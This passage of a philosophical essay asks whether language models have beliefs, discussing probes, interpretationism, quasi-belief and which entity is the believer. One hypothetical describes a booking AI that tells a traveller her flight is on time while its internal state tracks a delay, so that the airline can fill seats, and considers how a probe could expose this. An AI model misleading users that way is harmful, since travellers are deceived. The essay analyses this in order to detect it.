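| Turin is in Italy | True | High | High |
| Turin is in France | False | Low | Low |
| Turin is not in Italy | False | Low | High |
| Turin is not in France | True | High | Low |

The scores agree in the first two rows, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements may learn either one. If it learns the score that reverses under negation, it will get every negated statement wrong. The interpreter in the kitchen had the same problem with scenes that contained both a cup and a red object. The probe also needs training on negated statements, where the scores differ, just as the interpreter needed scenes with only one of the two objects.

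Marks and Tegmark argued in 2024 that sufficiently large models have a clear structure for truth and falsehood, and that researchers can make a model treat a true statement as false, or a false one as true, by changing this structure. But Friedman and Duede find no consensus that language models have beliefs. They point out that a probe might be tracking what is reasonable, or what experts widely believe, instead of what is true. The researchers' choice of concepts also affects what they find. In the Othello experiments, they got very different results when they classified positions by whose turn it was instead of by black and white.

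### When a representation counts as a belief

Suppose a probe finds a state in the booking machine that regularly goes with the 8:30 flight's being late. A thermometer also has a state that goes with the temperature, so more is needed for a belief. Friedman and Duede set out four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2024:

- Accuracy: the system's representations of this kind should be mostly true where we would expect it to have true beliefs, and their truth should help to explain its successes.
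- Coherence: they should fit together. If the machine represents the flight as late, it should not also represent it as punctual.
- Uniformity: the same kind of representation should occur across different subjects, and not only when the machine deals with flights.
- Use: the representations should help to produce what the system says and does.

Accuracy and coherence closely resemble the two parts of the principle of charity, applied to inner states instead of sentences. This is because a researcher who trains a probe relies on charity from the start. She labels "Turin is in Italy" as true and looks for whatever state goes with such statements, assuming the model is mostly right about them. If the model were wrong about nearly all of them, the labels would not match its states, and the probe would find either nothing or the wrong thing.

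An experiment on an older language model, GPT-J, shows that a representation can affect a model's output well beyond one sentence and still lack a logical connection expected of a belief. Chalmers describes how Meng and colleagues (2022) located the part of the network that mattered most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and changed it so that the model said "Rome". The model then also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". This is much like believing that Tahiti is east of Honolulu without any tendency to believe that Honolulu is west of Tahiti. Davidson would have doubted that such a state was a belief about where the tower is, however clearly researchers could locate it in the network.

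Goldstein and Levinstein treat whether language models represent the world and whether they have beliefs as separate questions. They are confident that the models represent the world. They take five conditions from the main theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them. The models' inner states carry information about the world, as in the Othello experiment, and they affect the output. They also take part in something like ordinary reasoning. They are arranged like the things they represent, so the states for different colours, for instance, are related to one another much as the colours are. Finally, they came about through training, which is a process of selection.

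Beliefs and desires also require dispositions to act. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a model's output is stable enough that pursuing goals is the best explanation of it. They think the model's behaviour in games suggests that it may be, but that this evidence is not decisive. So although they make the strongest case for inner representations, they still need evidence from behaviour to show that a model with such representations has beliefs.

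### Why reading the inside depends on behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that this dependence goes deeper. They use the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and merely accepting it, which means treating it as settled for the purpose of acting. A travel agent might think the 8:30 flight will probably be on time. She would book it for a client going on holiday, but for a client on the way to an operation, she might plan as if it will be late and book an earlier flight. Her belief is the same in both cases, but what she accepts depends on how much is at stake.

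Suppose a state in the booking machine corresponds to "The 8:30 will be late" and affects its bookings. The state might be a belief or an acceptance, since both influence action, can occur across many subjects, and have to be fairly coherent. To decide between them, the interpreter should change the stakes while keeping the evidence the same, and then do the reverse. The state is more like acceptance if it responds to what the client stands to lose, and more like belief if it responds only to news about the flight. A probe trained on a fixed list of true and false sentences can't distinguish the two, because nothing is at stake in any of the sentences.

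Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should begin with behaviour in many different settings and use probes alongside it. This is right about how to identify beliefs, but a machine's inner workings can still add evidence. The interpreter could apply the probe while she changes the stakes, and might find that the machine's confidence that there will be a delay stays the same while its bookings change. She would have trouble telling this from its bookings alone.

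Once the interpreter knows what an internal state does in ordinary cases, she can use it to correct what the machine says in an unusual one. Suppose that in thousands of bookings one state has appeared when a flight was likely to be late, and has led the machine to warn clients and rebook them. Then the state appears, but the machine tells a traveller that the flight is on time. If the airline has set the machine up to fill empty seats on that flight, the interpreter has good reason to think that the machine is saying something it doesn't believe. But she knows what the state is only from the other bookings, just as Lewis knows what is in the defective calculator's register only because other calculators of that model work.

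## What a machine that passes may be said to have

By now an interpreter may have everything she could reasonably ask of the booking machine. Its answers fit together and are mostly right, its bookings match its answers, and the engineers have found nothing inside it like Block's list of replies. She still has to decide whether to say that the machine has beliefs, to say more cautiously that it has something that works like belief, or to refuse to describe it in psychological terms at all, however well it behaves.

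### Belief

An interpretationist would say that the machine has beliefs. On this view, as Lederman and Mahowald describe it, a thing has beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict and explain its behaviour well by assuming that it has them and acts rationally on them. People meet this condition. If you know that a travel agent wants soup and believes that the café closes at two, you can predict roughly when she will leave her desk. Apples don't meet it, because supposing that an apple wants to reach the ground doesn't help anyone predict where it will fall.

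Lederman and Mahowald add that on this view beliefs are patterns in a thing's behaviour as a whole, so a belief need not correspond to any one inner part. If an engineer looked for the machine's belief about the 8:30 flight and found no single state for it, that would not show that the machine lacked the belief. The view doesn't require the machine to be conscious either.

The best argument for crediting the machine with beliefs is that we judge one another by behaviour too. The traveller credits the travel agent with beliefs because doing so makes sense of what the agent says and does, though she has never examined the agent's brain. If that is enough reason in the agent's case, anyone who denies that the machine has beliefs must identify a relevant difference between the two.

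Interpretationism owes much to Daniel Dennett. Byrne explains in *Interpretivism* that Dennett described three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. The first works from its physical make-up and the second from its design. The third, which Dennett called the intentional stance, treats the computer as a rational opponent with beliefs and desires, and it is the only one of much use in the middle of a game.

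The same method works for the booking machine. It reads the airline's record, so it ought to believe that the 8:30 is cancelled. Its job is to get clients to Turin, so it ought to want to get them there. The interpreter therefore predicts that it will book the 10:15.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the intentional stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about what a thing is really like. This fits some of Dennett's early remarks. But Byrne quotes a much bolder claim that Dennett made in 1979, and himself called perverse, that all there is to being a true believer is being reliably predictable from the intentional stance.

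Davidson is stricter than Dennett. He also wrote that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to learn about a speaker's beliefs, but he would not have accepted successful prediction as enough. We can predict a chess computer's moves very well by treating it as an opponent who wants to win, but Davidson denied that it really wants to win. Swampman is exactly as predictable as Davidson was, so by Dennett's claim he has beliefs as soon as he leaves the swamp, while Davidson held that he has none until he has a history.

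*AI Wellbeing* (2025) has names for this difference. Pure interpretationism holds that being interpretable as having certain beliefs is sufficient for having them. Supplemented interpretationism holds that it is sufficient only when certain background conditions are also met. If Davidson was an interpretationist, he was a supplemented one, and a suitable history was among his conditions.

### Quasi-belief

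In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers offers the term "quasi-belief", which lets the interpreter describe a booking machine without first settling an argument about Swampman. A system has a quasi-belief that the flight is late if its behaviour is interpretable as showing a belief that the flight is late. Roughly, this means the interpretation makes sense of what the system does and helps predict what it will do in a wide range of cases.

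The definition of a quasi-belief uses the interpretationist's test but doesn't conclude that whatever passes it has beliefs. A travel agent also has quasi-beliefs by this definition, so "quasi" doesn't mean "fake". If interpretationism is true, all quasi-beliefs are beliefs, but if it is false, some may not be. Chalmers argues that the language models people talk to have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and leaves open whether they have actual beliefs and desires. In a talk under the same title in May 2026, Chalmers described them as "at least quasi-agents".

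The word "quasi-belief" lets people who disagree about machine minds agree about much else. Smolin and Wilder's results show that capable models have something very like quasi-beliefs about patients and werewolves, and a sceptic can accept this and remain a sceptic. Block's machine would also have quasi-beliefs, although hardly anyone thinks it has beliefs, so it seems possible in principle to have quasi-beliefs without having beliefs.

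Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers will eventually have to decide whether a language model has a quasi-belief or an actual one. The definition of a quasi-belief leaves this open, and for predicting bookings the answer makes no difference. It does matter if the machine tells the traveller that her flight is on time when everything else it does suggests a quasi-belief that the flight is late. If the machine has beliefs and wants to mislead her, it has lied, but if it has only quasi-beliefs, it is a faulty or badly designed instrument and her complaint is against the airline.

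It also does not make the test easier to apply. The interpreter still has to decide how wide the range of cases must be and how often her predictions must come true, just as she would if she were attributing belief.

### Refusal, and the thermostat

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita argues that interpretationism attributes far too much to machines. It implies, he says, that the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess and that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to search a flat for dust. These descriptions may help us predict what the machines do, but he doesn't think they describe what is really going on. Words such as "know" and "want" suggest neural and motivational causes of behaviour that living things have and machines lack. He finds talk of quasi-beliefs no better, because it uses psychological words without their psychological meaning.

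One could say that a thermostat believes the room is at 17 degrees, wants it to be at 20, and turns on the heating because it thinks this will help. This description almost always predicts correctly what the thermostat will do. If successful prediction is sufficient for belief, then the thermostat has beliefs, which most people would take as a sign that the theory is flawed.

*AI Wellbeing* gives the usual reply, using thermometers as its example. Interpretationists like Dennett attribute beliefs to a thing only if doing so explains its behaviour *better* than treating it as a physical system or an artefact. The rule "It turns on the heating below 20 degrees" already covers everything a thermostat does, so attributing beliefs to it adds no explanation. No rule that short covers the booking machine, which has to deal with cancelled flights, anxious clients and questions nobody has asked before.

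This reply needs qualifying, because how much we gain by attributing beliefs depends on what we already know. A being that could calculate the path of every particle in the travel agent's body could predict her actions without referring to her beliefs, but she would still have them. So the gain must be measured either against other explanations a human interpreter could actually use, which would suit Davidson, or by the patterns that beliefs capture and calculations about particles leave out. For example, two travel agents with very different brains may both book the 10:15 because the 8:30 is cancelled, and we couldn't find what they have in common in a list of particles.

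Interpretationists can also accept very simple believers, and Lederman and Mahowald say that their view is compatible with this. Davidson's holism, however, excludes the thermostat because its supposed belief about the room has no other beliefs around it. If someone holds a match to the sensor, the thermostat will "believe" that the room is warm, and nothing it does could show whether it has mistaken the match for a warm room. Davidson can therefore exclude it without calculating what we gain by attributing beliefs to it.

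DeVita's argument looks weaker once interpretationists can exclude the thermostat. He suggests that Deep Blue may be processing data about positions instead of pondering its moves. But Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, points out that neural mechanisms produce our own utterances. Describing the mechanism doesn't by itself conflict with describing what someone believes.

DeVita's proposed replacement also brings back much of what he wants to avoid. He describes a "B-state", in which a system answers a question from its stored information and adds a degree of certainty between 0 and 1, and a "D-state", in which it ranks possible outputs by how well they serve a goal. To predict what the machine will book when it is 0.7 certain of a delay and the client has a connection, an interpreter would have to combine the two states. She would then be predicting choices from a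 degree of confidence and an order of preference, as Ramsey did with belief and desire.

DeVita is more convincing about how the words affect people. A traveller who reads that the machine "believes" her flight is on time may also suppose that it cares about her or would be embarrassed to be wrong, and nothing in the tests supports either idea. This risk of misunderstanding is a good reason to explain what one means by "belief", but it gives us no reason to think that the machine has none.

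Other objections depend more on how machines perform. Stone, in *Why ChatGPT Doesn't Think*, reports an argument by Vincent Zhang and Daniel Stoljar that systems like ChatGPT cannot think because genuine thinking requires rational responses to evidence. If a machine sensibly changes its bookings and answers whenever the news changes, anyone making this argument has to explain why that isn't a rational response.

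### What an ideal interpreter could find out

All this assumes that an interpreter who did her job perfectly would get the machine's beliefs right. Byrne turns the assumption into an explicit claim, which he calls interpretivism:

x believes that p if and only if an ideal interpreter with the right information would judge that x believes that p.

The claim is supposed to be knowable by reflection alone. It resembles the view that something is morally good if and only if a perfectly impartial observer would judge it to be good. The interpreter must not start out knowing what x believes, or the claim would be trivial. Her judgement is also a belief, so the claim takes belief for granted. Byrne concludes that even if the claim is true, it doesn't explain what having a belief consists in.

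Byrne distinguishes two interpreters. Dennett's uses our everyday methods but never makes a mistake in applying them. Davidson's is the radical interpreter, who has to work out a speaker's language with no prior knowledge of it. Byrne argues that both would miss some beliefs.

In Byrne's main example, you are walking alone through a forest and glimpse a rabbit in the grass. You think "a rabbit", show no sign of it, and soon forget. You certainly believed that there was a rabbit there, and if you had met a hunter a moment later, you might have told him. But nothing you did reveals the belief, so an interpreter who knew only your actual behaviour would miss it. She would also have to know what you would have done in other circumstances, and Byrne objects that real interpreters do not have that knowledge.

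With a language model, an interpreter can get some of this knowledge. Suppose the booking machine reads in the airline's record that the gate has changed, and the rest of the conversation has nothing to do with gates. An engineer can make twenty copies of the saved conversation, each ending just after that line, and ask each copy a different question. If the copies asked about the gate give the new number, the machine had at least taken in the change. Nobody can do this with a walker in a forest. The engineer can't ask every possible question, and the answers may vary by chance, but Byrne's objection is less serious for such machines than for people.

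Byrne also considers a weaker claim, that the interpreter may miss some beliefs but is always right about those she attributes. This would be enough for a behavioural test. He replies with the example of a man who looks at a cup, says there is a cup on the table, and reaches for it when the tea is ready. The man might think the cup is an illusion and want to hide this from whoever is tricking him. To rule this out, the interpreter again has to know what he would have done in other circumstances.

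On the weakest version, something thinks if the ideal interpreter would judge that it thinks, whatever its particular thoughts are. Byrne connects this version with Turing's test and suspects that it has no convincing counterexamples. He allows the interpreter to know facts about a thing's insides that would make people withdraw their verdict. The reliance of Block's robot on a list of stored replies would surely be such a fact, so the robot is not the counterexample it appears to be. The version may avoid counterexamples only because the interpreter can look inside when behaviour would mislead her.

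### When several interpretations fit

An interpreter who knew everything the machine would ever do might still have more than one acceptable interpretation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives a strong version of this thesis, on which there will always be rival interpretations of a speaker's language and no objective criterion can decide between them. The interpreter who had heard "gavroo" only in the presence of hares had too little evidence, whereas indeterminacy would remain even if she had all the evidence.

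A catalogue could give every object in the world its own number. An interpreter could then take "the 8:30" to refer to a flight's catalogue number rather than the flight, and "is late" to be true of the numbers of late things rather than the things themselves. "The 8:30 is late" would be true in exactly the same circumstances on this interpretation as on the ordinary one. If the interpreter changed all the other names and descriptions in the same way, nothing the machine said about flights would favour one interpretation over the other.

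Davidson thought this was as harmless as having both Fahrenheit and Celsius for temperature. He made the same point with numbers for how much someone values three options. If 1, 2 and 3 represent the values correctly, so do −17, −2 and 13, because each set puts the options in the same order with equal gaps. One only has to keep to one scale. Combining the flight from the ordinary interpretation with the numbers from the strange one would be like reading 32 on a Fahrenheit thermometer and taking it to mean 32 degrees Celsius.

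The comparison works well for the catalogue, since there is an exact rule for getting from one interpretation to the other. Other cases are harder. Suppose that on one interpretation the booking machine expects the 8:30 to be punctual but hates taking risks, and on another it expects a delay and doesn't mind risks much. Both explain why it books the earlier flight. If everything it would ever do fitted both, Davidson would have to say there is no fact about whether it expects a delay. Someone who thinks beliefs are inner states would say one interpretation is wrong, and would look inside the machine to find out which.

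Byrne suggests that an interpretationist should have the ideal interpreter report such cases as indeterminate instead of choosing one interpretation. The interpreter would then attribute to the machine only what all the good interpretations share, such as the belief that the 8:30 leaves before the 10:15.

Such rival interpretations rarely last long with people, because people talk about delays, risks and their own worries in many different ways. If a machine only booked flights, its behaviour might never provide enough evidence to decide between them. So the narrower a machine's behaviour, the fewer definite beliefs an interpreter can attribute to it, even if she predicts everything it does.

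### Who the believer would be

So far "the machine" has stood for whatever the traveller is talking to. With a language model, there are several things that this could be. Congdon lists the four candidates that Chalmers considers:

- **The model.** This is the trained network itself, with one set of parameters that can run in thousands of places at once.
- **A hardware instance.** This is a particular set of chips running the model.
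- **A virtual instance.** This is a running copy of the model in the software sense, which may be spread over several computers.
- **A thread.** This is the series of steps that produces one conversation, wherever each step takes place.

Chalmers chooses a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, because information builds up over the conversation and affects what happens next, much as it does in a believer. If the traveller mentions that she has a connection in Turin, every later answer in that conversation can take it into account, but answers in other conversations can't, unless the system has a memory that the conversations share. The parameters are a worse candidate because they don't change while she types. The chips are worse still, because a company may use different chips for her next message, and the same chips may be serving a hundred other travellers.

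Chalmers compares this with the television series *Severance*, whose characters have an operation that separates their memories of work from their memories of home, so that each has one brain but two streams of memory. *Tools agents and sycophantic things* similarly treats each conversation, for practical purposes only, as a separate subject for the intentional stance, with no self that persists between conversations.

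Thousands of threads would say that Turin is in Italy because they run on the same parameters. It seems odd to explain this as thousands of believers who happen to agree. One could say that the model stores the information and each thread believes it, just as people who have read the same guidebook each have their own belief about Turin.

Murray Shanahan, the computer scientist whose objection Cappelen and Dever discussed, doubts that we should look for a single believer behind a model's words. He and two colleagues proposed in 2023 that we think of a conversational model as playing a role. When an actor playing Hamlet says that he has seen a ghost, we don't conclude that the actor believes in ghosts. A model can play a helpful assistant in the same way, and the model, if it believes anything, need not believe what the assistant says.

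Shanahan and his colleagues recognise that the comparison with an actor has limits. In a guessing game they discuss, a model says that it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. When the user asks for the answer, the model names an object that fits its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object that also fits. A person who did this would be cheating by changing the object she had in mind, but the model may never have settled on one. They therefore describe the model as maintaining many possible characters and narrowing them down as the conversation goes on.

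Still, playing a role well requires information that doesn't belong to the role. A model that plays a travel agent in 1925 has to avoid mentioning flights that didn't exist yet, so it must somehow take account of when they began. If the same information guides it in every role, an interpreter has some reason to attribute beliefs to whatever plays the roles. She could also attribute beliefs to the character, if it behaves consistently long enough to be interpreted. Interpretationists would find it hard to object, since they require only the right pattern of behaviour.

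### One flight, two personas

What counts as a contradiction depends on whether we attribute beliefs to a model or to the personas it plays. Suppose an airline uses one model for two personas: Marco, a cheerful sales assistant, and Dr Bruni, a cautious adviser for passengers with medical needs. Both can read the same record, in which the 8:30 flight was late on 9 of the last 30 days. Marco says that the flight is reliable and Dr Bruni says that it isn't, though further questions show that they mean the same thing by "reliable".

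| Who the believer is | Marco and Dr Bruni in separate conversations | The model switches from Marco to Dr Bruni in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The model | One believer contradicts itself | One believer contradicts itself |
| The hardware | A contradiction only if the same chips produced both answers | The same |
| The conversation | Two believers disagree | One believer contradicts itself or changes its mind |
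| The persona | Two believers disagree | Two believers disagree |
| Nobody yet, because both are roles | No evidence of a contradiction | No evidence of a contradiction |

The second row is a good reason to reject the hardware as the believer, since whether someone has contradicted himself shouldn't depend on which computer was available. It is harder to choose between the other candidates, and the choice affects how to interpret the experiments on consistency. Researchers who ask each question in a fresh session are testing the model. But if Chalmers is right about what the believer is, they are comparing the answers of different believers, and a poor score shows that the model produces believers who disagree with each other, not that any of them is incoherent.

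An interpreter could abuse this freedom by attributing any two contradictory answers to different believers. If she divides the machine finely enough, every believer will be consistent because it has said only one thing. Davidson's holism limits how finely she can divide it, because having one belief requires having many others, and something that has said only one thing doesn't have enough of them. The division also has to follow how information moves. If Marco uses what the traveller told Dr Bruni a minute earlier, there is little reason to count Marco and Dr Bruni as two believers.

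She can test the roles the way Friedman and Duede recommended for telling belief from acceptance, by keeping the evidence fixed while she changes the rest. She could ask each persona how many of the last 30 flights were late, and then ask each to book a seat for a passenger who must not miss an operation. If both say nine and both avoid the 8:30, they probably disagreed only about how to talk to customers, and she can attribute the same belief about the flight to both. If Marco books the 8:30 for that passenger, his cheerfulness affects more than his words, and she has to decide whether one believer is being inconsistent or two believers disagree.
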